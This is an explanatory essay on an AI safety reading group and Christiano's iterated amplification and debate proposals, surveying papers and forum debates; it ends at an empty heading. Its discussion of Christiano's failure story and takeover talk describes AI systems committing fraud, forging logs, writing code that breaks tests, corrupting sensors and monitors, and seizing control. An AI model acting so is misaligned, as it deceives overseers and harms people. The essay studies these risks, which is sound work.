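# Søren Elverlin's reading group and the alignment proposals of Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler

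## The reading group and how its host criticizes a text

Søren Elverlin hosts the AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets online to read and debate texts on AI safety. AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Much of the field deals with alignment, which roughly means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler have written well-known alignment proposals, and both have been guests of the group. Christiano is a machine learning researcher who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team and was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Drexler first became known for writing about nanotechnology and later turned to AI.

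By early 2017, Elverlin was running the group every week. He published slides before each meeting and presented the article himself, so people could attend without having read it. His 2019 announcement, AI Safety Reading Group, lists Robin Hanson, Rohin Shah, Scott Garrabrant, Christiano and Drexler among the group's earlier guests. The group met on Skype then. It later met bi-weekly for a time, and by 2025 it was meeting on Thursdays in Gathertown, a virtual meeting space.

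The format has hardly changed. After small talk and a round of introductions, the host summarizes the paper. The summary takes about 20 minutes according to *AISafety.com Reading Group*, the group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, and about half an hour according to newer announcements. Open discussion follows, and at the end the members choose the next paper.

The group uploads the host's summary to YouTube but doesn't promise to upload the discussion, where members and guests would push back, so the public record leans towards the host's side. The group's website also lists the sessions, and some meetings have slides. Drexler asked Elverlin not to upload one question session. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a public collection of alignment texts, lists the group's channel among its sources, so transcripts of some talks probably exist, but no written version of the sessions on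 Christiano's proposals has surfaced. The written evidence for Elverlin's opinions is mostly announcements and forum threads written by him and others.

### The single dangerous agent

Many of the people who worried about AI in the 2010s shared one picture, which came largely from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A forum user called Fods12 laid out the book's argument as a chain of premises in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018); the EA Forum's page *Superintelligence (book)* now lists the posts under the name James Fodor. According to this argument, people will probably build a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means that no power on Earth can stop it from doing as it pleases. It will take most of the resources within its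 reach and probably use them for something that humans do not value.

If all of this is true, you can't fix mistakes afterwards, so the agent has to have acceptable goals before it gets the advantage.

Christiano and Drexler mattered to people with this picture because each offered a way to block a different step in it. Christiano addressed the last step. He allowed that AI systems might become far more capable than people, and looked for ways to train them so that they would still be trying to help. Drexler questioned whether there had to be an agent at all. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI consists of many services that each do a particular task, and no single system has to have goals of its own about the world. If either is right, the outlook is much better than Bostrom's, but if both are wrong, their proposals are dangerous because they would reassure people who ought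 to be worried.

*Prosaic alignment* is the attempt to align advanced AI built with roughly today's machine learning methods, without waiting for new theory. Christiano's work is the best-known example. The approach appeals to people who expect powerful AI to arrive before anyone understands minds deeply, but it worries those who think today's methods are the problem.

*Outer alignment* means choosing a training objective that rewards what people want. *Inner alignment* means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Suppose a company trains an assistant on user ratings. If users rate flattery above accuracy, the assistant learns to flatter because that is what the company rewarded, so outer alignment has failed. If the ratings are flawless but the assistant has picked up some other aim that happened to earn good ratings during training, inner alignment has failed, and people may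 not notice until the assistant faces a new situation.

*Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. It is hard to achieve because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The group spent an evening on the "hard problem of corrigibility" posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Elverlin tried a prompt on GPT-4 that Yudkowsky had suggested for inducing the right kind of reasoning, and reported that it didn't seem to work. GPT-4 treated the task as a search for design errors in itself, and its output included no claim that it had become more corrigible. One prompt on one model is weak evidence about corrigibility, but the test does show that Elverlin checks a text's suggestions before presenting them.

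### Answering a critic paragraph by paragraph

Fodor's critique got two sessions. Its main charge is that Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them as the argument requires. In the first sense, intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. In the second it is a single measurable quantity, something like IQ. In the third it is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. Fodor then rated how plausible each step of the argument would be under each sense:

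| Step in the argument | All human cognitive abilities | A single quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very fast | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| AI gains every "superpower", such as hacking and manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| AI has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| AI never revises its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

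No column makes all four steps likely, and Fodor considered this fatal.

The row on fast self-improvement is the easiest to examine because it has some mathematics behind it. If intelligence is one quantity *I*, and an AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its current level, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI* and intelligence grows exponentially. Fodor objected that if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, there is no single *I* to put into the equation. Being good at chess may have nothing to do with being good at designing chess programs.

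One commenter answered that several abilities can reinforce one another. If a vector **x** of abilities follows d**x**/d*t* = *A***x**, the commenter argued, the same runaway growth occurs when the eigenvalues of the matrix *A* are positive. This condition is stronger than necessary. One eigenvalue with a positive real part is enough for growth from almost any starting point, and *A* has one whenever no ability hinders another and some of them improve each other in a loop. Fodor replied that abilities might also inhibit each other, and that Bostrom had not made this argument anyway. Both points are fair, but the first matters more to whether AI will improve itself quickly, since the second is about the book.

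In a short comment on the thread, Elverlin told Fodor that the critique raised "many interesting points", said that he had found it worthwhile to answer it paragraph by paragraph, and linked to the two recordings. His comment documents his method quite well but includes none of his answers. The replies about eigenvalues and chess come from other people.

He did the same thing at greater length with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had gone through the classic arguments for AI risk on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the 158-minute interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, in July of that year. Elverlin strongly recommended it and then recorded 80 minutes of reply over two sessions. In the post that went with the videos, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI*, he complained that interviews suit "critical text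 analysis" badly because speakers can't place every qualifier with care and don't cite the passages they criticize. His central objection was that a number of the arguments Garfinkel attacked are not in *Superintelligence* or in *The AI Foom Debate*, an earlier exchange on how fast AI might improve itself.

This objection has the merit that anyone with the books can check it. But it is limited, because people may well believe in AI risk because of arguments that Bostrom never quite made, and Garfinkel's criticism would still apply to them. Howie Lempel, who had conducted the interview, pointed Elverlin to four documents in which Garfinkel had written out some of the arguments. Elverlin, who had complained about a lack of precise text, conceded that he had seen the documents and dismissed them early on, that this "might have been a mistake", and that he would now read them carefully.

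Elverlin could be precise himself. Lempel had asked Garfinkel to assume that narrow AI systems were very good at programming AI, among other things, and Garfinkel gave a broad answer about doing science. Elverlin cited the minute in his video where he said this was a point to press further, and Lempel agreed that pressing further would have been useful.

### When the host loses patience

Another session covered an interview with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who had said that an AI with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paperclips, the standard joke example of a worthless goal. Elverlin wrote the next day that he had made his "most strident and impolite presentation yet". He had called the remark fundamentally mistaken and the sort of argument made by someone who had not read *Superintelligence*. He admitted that this was ad hominem and said it pained him, but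 he thought somebody had to say that the emperor had no clothes.

The natural reply to Davis's remark is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that you can infer little about a system's final goals from its level of intelligence. An AI could fully understand that people find paperclips pointless and still go on making them. Elverlin has used the thesis this way elsewhere, objecting in a comment that point 17 of a fictional scenario seemed to contradict it.

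But the jibe about not having read the book doesn't settle much, because Fodor had read it, cited pages from it, and came to a similar view. Fodor argued that an agent with all human cognitive abilities could also reflect on its own goals, and would grow dissatisfied with one as narrow as paperclips. Other commenters on the critique answered that being able to reflect doesn't make anyone want to change, and pointed to brilliant people with terrible aims. Their position seems stronger, at least against the claim that absurd goals are *highly* unlikely. Davis, though, apparently got a put-down rather than an argument like theirs. Someone who replied to Elverlin was sympathetic, saying that you sometimes can't build a solid argument in five minutes when the other person starts from very different assumptions.

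Session 264 criticized OpenAI's published plan for alignment. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for publishing it, and in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their co-worker Rob passed on their call for other companies to publish theirs. The plan had three parts: training on human feedback, using AI to help people evaluate AI, and having AI do alignment research. The presenter, probably Elverlin since the host normally presents, wrote up the talk as *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, after a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The presenter thought the plan fell short on every item. The most serious objection was that OpenAI needed an AI capable enough to do alignment research yet too limited to be dangerous. The presenter considered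 this implausible because people had called much easier problems "AGI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

A reader asked which problems those were. The presenter's list included self-driving and the optical detection of objects. The second is a weak example, because ordinary software had been detecting objects for years by then. The presenter made the claim concrete by offering to bet that, no more than three months after AI became able to contribute as much to alignment research as *Superintelligence* did, it would also be able to drive from New York to San Francisco.

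The longest reply was almost certainly from Christiano, since the writer had moved a blog to ai-alignment.com, where *Paul's research agenda FAQ* sends readers for most of his writing. The presenter had written that the goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone, and had accused OpenAI of diluting the word. Christiano answered that the word had never meant only that, and that he used it for building AI systems "that are trying to do what their operators want them to do". The presenter conceded the history and, admitting to moving the goalposts, made the narrower claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment is just capability. Christiano partly agreed and drew a useful distinction. He wrote that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment.

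By 2025 Elverlin was sometimes speaking alongside people who disagreed with him. One such discussion was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Elverlin firmly supported the book. According to Longshot AI's *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which paraphrases another book club's meeting and may not have his exact words, he thought the book's presentation and proposed solutions were the best available. According to the same notes, he called one idea in the philosopher William MacAskill's review, making superintelligences extremely risk averse, "incredibly stupid" and said people had rejected it 20 years before.

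Petr Kašpárek, who was at the same meeting, had written a substantial critique of the book's chapter 4. The first announcement of *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* listed that critique as the topic, with a "joint presentation / response". The revised announcement listed the chapter itself as the main reading. The group would discuss it point by point, starting with a joint presentation by Kašpárek and Elverlin. According to the announcement, the two had put "quite a bit of effort" into understanding each other but still disagreed about the conclusion.

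## Christiano's iterated amplification and debate

People usually train an AI system by showing it what to do or by rating what it did. This works only as long as they can tell good work from bad. Nobody can tell right away whether an economic policy is good, and waiting years for the results gives a model very little feedback to learn from. Developers can instead reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but this risks a failure of outer alignment. Christiano helped develop two schemes for tasks that are hard to judge, iterated amplification and debate. In both, AI systems help a person supervise AI systems.

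### Splitting a question and learning the answer

*Iterated amplification* is a training scheme in which a person helped by copies of a model answers harder questions, and a new model learns to imitate the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person splits the question into parts, such as which design is more useful, what each one costs and what could go wrong. Copies of the model answer these, and the person weighs the answers and chooses a design. This choice involves values as well as facts, because someone has to decide how much extra cost a faster journey is worth.

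The next step is *distillation*, which means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system, in this case the person working with all the copies. The new model learns to produce their answer in one step. Copies of it then take over the subquestions, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses a compact notation for iterated amplification. If M is the model, Amp(M) is a person answering a question with access to M, and training makes M imitate Amp(M). When M improves, Amp(M) improves too, so M's target stays slightly better than M. At the start, M answers at random and doesn't help the person. M then learns to copy the person's simple answers, which lets the person answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If everything goes well, the final model gives roughly the answers that an enormous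 team of people would have reached together. M can still learn if the teamwork is inefficient, for example if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) gives a condition for repeating the cycle of amplification and distillation. Amplification raises a system's ability by some amount *a*, and distillation lowers it by some amount *d* because the fast model is an imperfect copy. The cycle is worth running only while *a* is greater than *d*.

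The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop can learn anything when nobody supplies the correct answers to hard questions. No people took part. A hand-written program played the human, and it knew how to split a question but had no efficient way to solve the whole problem by splitting alone. Christiano and colleagues tried five puzzles:

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
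|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the rounds, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
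| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained directly on correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed only thousands of calls to the program, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The number of calls was this low because a second model learned to predict how the program splits questions and then replaced it.

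The training loop worked, but the researchers already knew a clean way to break each puzzle into parts. They said the experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world questions.

### Forty steps and the basin of attraction

Suppose a person splits each question into three, for three rounds. The final answer then depends on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 human-sized steps. If each step fails independently 1% of the time and all of them must succeed, the whole fails about 33% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). With two more rounds, there are 364 steps and the whole fails about 97% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration, but a mild version of the effect appeared in the 2018 experiments, where accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level of splitting because a correct answer needed several correct subanswers.

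This result depends heavily on the assumption that every step must succeed. If three independent copies did each step and the majority decided, a step would fail about 0.03% of the time and the whole task only about 1.2%. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so they are unlikely to be independent. Other checks don't need independence. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program compared the suggested first step with a random alternative and kept the better one, and it returned a question mark when the subanswers didn't fit together.

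Christiano's answer to such worries is corrigibility. In a comment on Nguyen's overview, he wrote that amplification "isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes", only catastrophic actions that the AI takes on purpose. On this view, a wrong answer somewhere in the 40 steps is tolerable as long as the system is still trying to help. A corrigible system also helps to correct its own errors. Even if it knows only roughly what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would prefer it to know better, so it will welcome correction and build successors that are closer to what the overseer wants.

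Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead to the same good outcome, which is why people speak of a *basin of attraction* around corrigibility. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He also thought corrigibility was an easier target than human values as a whole, since an AI needn't understand people very well to infer that they would object to being killed or lied to.

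In the 40-step example, a system that caught and repaired nine out of ten failures would reduce the 33% to about 4%. The main question is whether it would catch and repair the failures that matter.

Elverlin's own view of amplification and debate is unclear, and the recorded objections come from other people. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page lists two 2018 posts by Stuart Armstrong, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* and *Disagreement with Paul: alignment induction*. The second title refers to the argument that if the first system is aligned, and every aligned system produces an aligned successor, then the last system is also aligned. This argument depends on the premise about successors. A weak system may behave well only because it can't do any harm or hasn't identified any harmful options, in which case its good behaviour doesn't show how a stronger successor will behave.

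Distillation makes this harder to check, because the new model only has to match the answers. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it may reach them in a completely different way from the person and the copies. This makes the model faster and more flexible, but careful human-sized steps during training then don't guarantee anything about what it aims at afterwards, which is the inner alignment problem again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of amplification with an added safeguard, in which the person and the copies inspect the new model from time to time as it learns.

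*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* also criticizes relying on inspection and repair. It uses the analogy of building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. Leaks and drag show up in the lake, so you fix them. But the customer wants a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that you need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

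The storm stands for the point when an AI has run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought hard about its own aims. Before then, engineers can train away every bad behaviour they notice without knowing whether they removed the cause or taught the system to pass the tests. An AI that sincerely wants to help is in much the same position, because it too can only guess what it will want after that point.

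Yudkowsky, who published a long challenge to Christiano's proposal in May 2018, had a different notion of corrigibility. He wanted an AI that somehow understands that it may be flawed and keeps understanding this as it learns. According to the essay, there is no basin around that property, so the designers have to get it right the first time and can then take their time correcting everything else.

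The essay is persuasive against the basin argument as Christiano stated it, since an AI can't report a flaw it has no way of finding. The author's further claim that this route is "near guaranteed to fail" is much harder to accept. The author reached that estimate by imagining AI designs, listing ways each could go wrong unnoticed, and forming a gut feeling about the total, and admits that this method could overstate the risk. Christiano didn't treat success as assured either, since he told Filan that alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

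### Two debaters and a judge

Debate has attracted more research than amplification lately. *Make AI solve it*, a section of an online review of alignment work, lists six papers on debate and has no entry for amplification.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person. Each debater earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend the whole story while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it.

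Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI writes a large change to a piece of software, and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second replies that one step, a library call, doesn't behave as the first claims. The first cites the documentation, and the second responds that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up a version number, rather than understand the whole change.

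Amplification also breaks a problem into pieces, but unlike debaters, the independent copies that answer the subquestions have no side to defend.

The mathematics of debate looked very encouraging. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time. There was much less experimental evidence. In 2018 the inventors had run one basic experiment, on images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal.

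### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described experiments in which people played both the honest and dishonest debaters on physics questions. The dishonest side found many tricks, and better rules dealt with most of them. For instance, some debaters exploited ambiguous words, so the rules now let an opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. Because a person can't be copied, a teammate stood in for the copy in the experiments.

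None of the fixes solved the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument that must contain a flaw, but neither side knows where. The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. The honest debater gives a proof that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so there are none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, but they worried about the physics debates, where the bad arguments looked like good ones.

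A debater can build such an argument for any false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Defending each in the same way produces four statements, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false, so a judge who checks a statement at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. The honest debater can only say that each statement has a small chance of being wrong.

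But a liar can say the same about an honest argument. If one error in the 40 steps of the earlier example would ruin the conclusion, an opponent can insist that there probably is one, even when every step is correct, so the judge hears the same complaint whether or not the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make them wrong. In complexity theory terms, this reduces the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to MA, where someone has to write out the whole proof for checking.

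Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. You can't always tell a good split from a bad one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

### Making the liar find the mistake

The original theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this to a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every part of the code works, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

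The 2025 protocol keeps the short debates but changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, she can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can compete with Alice on average using comparable computation, and that an honest Alice can win if her argument is *stable*.

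Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The 40-step chain is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to 67%. A claim supported by many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem, which had failed because of how the earlier draft defined stability. Three later co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and repaired the error.

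This is progress, but the judge still has no way to tell a long, fragile, honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. That is the safe choice, but debate's usefulness then depends on how often important truths have stable arguments, which is still an open question.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play the new game. They gave small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions about long passages and had stronger models check the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou concluded that models can't necessarily learn a game through training just because its incentives are good in theory, and they called the failure structural rather than a matter of scale.

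Their evidence for the second point is weak. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was splitting, and its behaviour barely changed during training, as you would expect if the models were too small. They also acknowledged that they hadn't measured obfuscation, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the protocol prevents it.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

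The larger experiments of 2026 used short exchanges, so they provide more evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and less about flaws hidden in long arguments.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. A model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model judged them without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, but adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

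The gain of two percentage points is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

However, in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 150 words, though some needed more room. The critic's early wins are awkward for the claim that truth has the advantage, since a critic that wins almost every time must be beating many correct solutions.

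*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. It found that debate did better once the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human participants across five experiments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

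Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so debate moved people from below chance to slightly above it. This is a real improvement, but still a poor signal for training a powerful AI. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this could easily be chance. Groups did better, with accuracy under weighted voting rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

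AI judges gave mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed a case together, outnumbered judges switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

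## Christiano's story of failure and Elverlin's view of the outcome

Amplification and debate are meant to keep human judgement useful when AI systems do work that people can't check. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagined a world where people never quite manage this. They judge AI systems by results instead, and build more and more machinery to measure them.

### Judging by results

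The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, design robots, invest money and help the US military choose its drones. At first people can follow what is going on. Then factory designs and investment arguments become too complicated for anyone to assess, so developers can no longer train a system to produce designs that look good to an expert. They train it on outcomes instead, such as whether the company pays its shareholders or whether American cities survive in war games.

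Some of these systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, where the balance looks healthy until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications, so everyone outside thinks the city is fine.

People fix each of these problems quite easily. If a fraud comes to light later, the adviser gets a large penalty in training. If someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures count. Satellites now monitor the city too. The systems learn that today's bank balance is only a clue to their eventual reward, and that they must also avoid anything looking suspicious next year.

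But a penalty for discovered fraud can teach a system either to be honest or to avoid only the fraud that people will discover. Christiano came back to this in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In his examples, a system might flatter its users, write code that breaks the tests people run on it, forge logs, or replace the software that people use to inspect a server. If people catch it and give it a low reward, it may stop misbehaving or make sure that nobody can catch it next time. He said it was unclear which of the two would result from training.

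Early in the boom this hardly matters, because people still understand enough to discover most frauds. They keep adding layers, such as audits of the auditors, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred other cameras can see it. When criminals start using drones to steal and kidnap, new regulations stop the attacks by making them traceable. Everyone can see that the regulations work, though nobody really understands them. By this time, AI systems are building and running most of the layers.

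People could still shut the factories down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it convincing forecasts of this. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and healthier people, so it isn't obvious what the harm is.

Warnings gradually lose their meaning. People train watchdog systems to find dangers, and the systems always find some. Ordinary AI auditors then report no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators can take a factory apart but can't tell what the parts are for.

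The systems prevent any disaster that would show up on camera, because it also shows up in the forecasts, but they don't prevent disasters that no sensor records. In the end machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No single better decision late in the story would have saved everyone, because people can improve the sensors only by recognizing new kinds of danger themselves, and they are far too slow.

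One commenter asked why rival AI systems wouldn't expose the plot, since an inspector could presumably earn a lot of reward for reporting it. Christiano agreed that the systems compete all the time, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, and that people would train some of them to explain risks. So the plan works only if it still doesn't look clearly bad to people after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

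This is probably the weakest step in the story, since every attempt to explain the danger has to fail. It is also the step that debate should help with. When another commenter asked why researchers in the story don't use debate, Christiano answered that they do train the AI systems with such methods, or more likely with better ones. So he was imagining a world in which his own proposals, or their successors, aren't enough. One reason this might happen is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest inspector may know that something is wrong without being able to show where.

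### How likely Christiano thought the story was

Christiano didn't offer the story as his forecast. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

Multiplying these three figures together, which gives between 0.1% and 0.8%, is not a valid way to estimate the story's probability. The figures are connected, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely. A percentile also measures only how far an assumption is from what Christiano expected, and many different stories could share the same assumptions.

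Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem in the story. Every system pursues what its training rewarded, which is outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight. Christiano told a commenter that this was one of the least realistic parts. A system might instead care only about the reward data for its own copy, and so need to seize only the hardware it runs on. Or it might have an unrelated goal and behave well until it has enough power to stop people from correcting it. He thought failure would usually come earlier in both cases.

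In Christiano's story, the world goes from somewhat weird to completely transformed in about three years. He guessed that the real transition could take anywhere from 3 to 30 years, and he thought a slower one would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. The story also shows a more competent and united society than he expected. He thought AI systems would probably be committing fraud and theft everywhere much earlier than in the story, until the mechanisms for correcting them broke down.

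The AI Safety Reading Group announced a discussion of the story for 8 July, almost certainly in 2021, since Christiano had posted it that April. No slides or recording of the session have surfaced, so Elverlin's criticism of the story, if he had any, is unknown.

### Elverlin on what happens to people without power

Elverlin has written about how AI might turn out in several EA Forum comments on other people's posts. None of these comments mentions Christiano's story.

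Elverlin's comment closest to Christiano's story is a reply to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's.) The scenarios ranged from mass suffering and extinction to a large rise in everyone's welfare. In between were outcomes such as an AI keeping a thousand people alive on a space station, or taking control without bloodshed and making people much better off while stopping them from settling space. Elverlin objected that seven of these intermediate scenarios are not in a stable equilibrium. He wrote that people who are "powerless, worthless and an obstacle to those in power" just end up dead.

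This reason doesn't apply to all seven. In one of them, AI causes a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity but does not take control, so the survivors aren't powerless.

Christiano's story partly supports Elverlin's view. The comfortable period ends, and people lose control even though every measurement of their lives is improving. But the comfortable period continues for some time after people have lost most of their power, because the machines still need their approval, and people become worthless to the machines only when the machines can forge it.

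What happens then is less certain. Asked how bad the ending was, Christiano gave two possibilities. The machines may kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, since that is probably the easiest way to deal with them. Or the machines may set aside a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy but without power. They might do this out of moral pluralism or niceness, or as a kind of bargain if they suspect they are in a simulation run by people who got alignment right and would reward them for treating humans well.

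In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. These estimates imply that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most humans. The poll's author told Elverlin that Christiano believes most humans would survive, which makes Christiano sound more confident than his estimates suggest.

Survival without power does not seem inherently unstable, since an AI that nobody can challenge could keep almost any arrangement going for as long as it wanted. Keeping people alive might also require very little sacrifice from the AI. One participant in the thread estimated that sparing the Earth would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month and forfeit roughly a trillionth of the value it could gain.

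Still, the AI would need a reason to spare humans, even if doing so took few resources. Christiano told another commenter that no machine in his story cared about humans getting what they want, so human survival in that story depends on motives that the training didn't aim for. Elverlin is right that death is a serious possibility, but he states it as a near certainty and gives no argument that would rule out the AI caring even slightly about people.

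The disagreement affects what people mean by "doom". About 80% of the 21 people who answered the poll's first question didn't count losing control to AI as doom. If Elverlin is right, the distinction makes little practical difference, because people who lost control would soon die.

The poll also asked what probability of doom would make it unacceptable to develop AGI. Elverlin thought this was the same as asking how many people you are willing to kill in expectation, and he called both a million and a billion monstrous answers. The poll's author replied that even a 0.01% risk of extinction comes to about a million expected deaths, and asked whether AGI might save more people than that by ending poverty or preventing an engineered pandemic. The reply shows that Elverlin's standard is extremely strict. It doesn't address his other complaint, that nobody has the right to take this risk unilaterally,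 though the author did ask whether a vote at the UN would satisfy him.

### Safety frameworks and a five-year delay

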